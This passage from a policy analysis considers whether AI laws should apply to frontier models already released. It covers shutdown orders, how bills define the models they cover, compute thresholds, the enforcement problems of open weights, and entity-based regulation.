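| Anthropic's draft bill | Court order to halt release or use | Could be halted |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Reports on new or substantially modified models; yearly audits of developers | No report, but the developer faces audits |

The kill-switch bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Such fines could persuade the company behind a hosted model to comply, but a developer that has published its weights cannot fully obey the order, whatever the fine. Lawmakers would have to exempt that developer for existing copies or leave it permanently in breach.

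Definitions could also cause disputes over which existing models are covered. The ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels when it used the more helpful software. ARC Prize does not claim that this amounts to general human-level intelligence, but people could disagree about whether the ban covers such a model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Energy Department could change only with Congress's approval. As a result, the department could not quickly extend the bill to a smaller, older model that proved dangerous.

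### No exemption, or no retroactive rule

One argument for exempting no models is that a model's danger does not depend on its release date. Another is that developers who only have to submit a model for testing do not face the refitting costs that help justify exempting existing power plants. There are few frontier models, and large companies own most of them, so a government could give developers six months to have every hosted and internal model tested. Without an exemption for existing models, developers would also gain nothing by rushing a release to avoid the rules.

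*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the law can tolerate many risks because a company or its insurer pays the victims afterwards, but that no one could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some developers describe. It therefore calls for licensing and independent testing before deployment. That reasoning applies equally to a dangerous model already in use.

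Opponents of any retroactive rule can answer that people have built their work around these models. Most of the users who suddenly lost Fable 5 had done nothing wrong. Testers are also scarce, and they may do more good testing the next model than one that rivals have overtaken. The objection is even stronger for open weights, because enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private computers for files that people downloaded lawfully. Scher and colleagues do not propose that, even though they want to halt frontier development altogether.

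Developers can also argue for exemptions on the basis of their financial commitments. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. But most of that money must be for models that do not exist yet, so it does little to justify exempting those that do. The company's draft prospectus also reportedly warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors would find it hard to claim that regulation surprised them.

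These objections justify giving advance notice and letting people legally keep weights they have already downloaded. They are weaker against testing a hosted model while it stays on sale, because its customers lose nothing unless it fails the test.

Lawmakers could also avoid much of the problem by regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because risk increasingly comes from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run a model. A developer would then have to manage the risks of everything it runs, and officials would less often have to decide whether an update had created a new model. Such laws would still not cover most people who hold downloaded weights, because they are not large developers.
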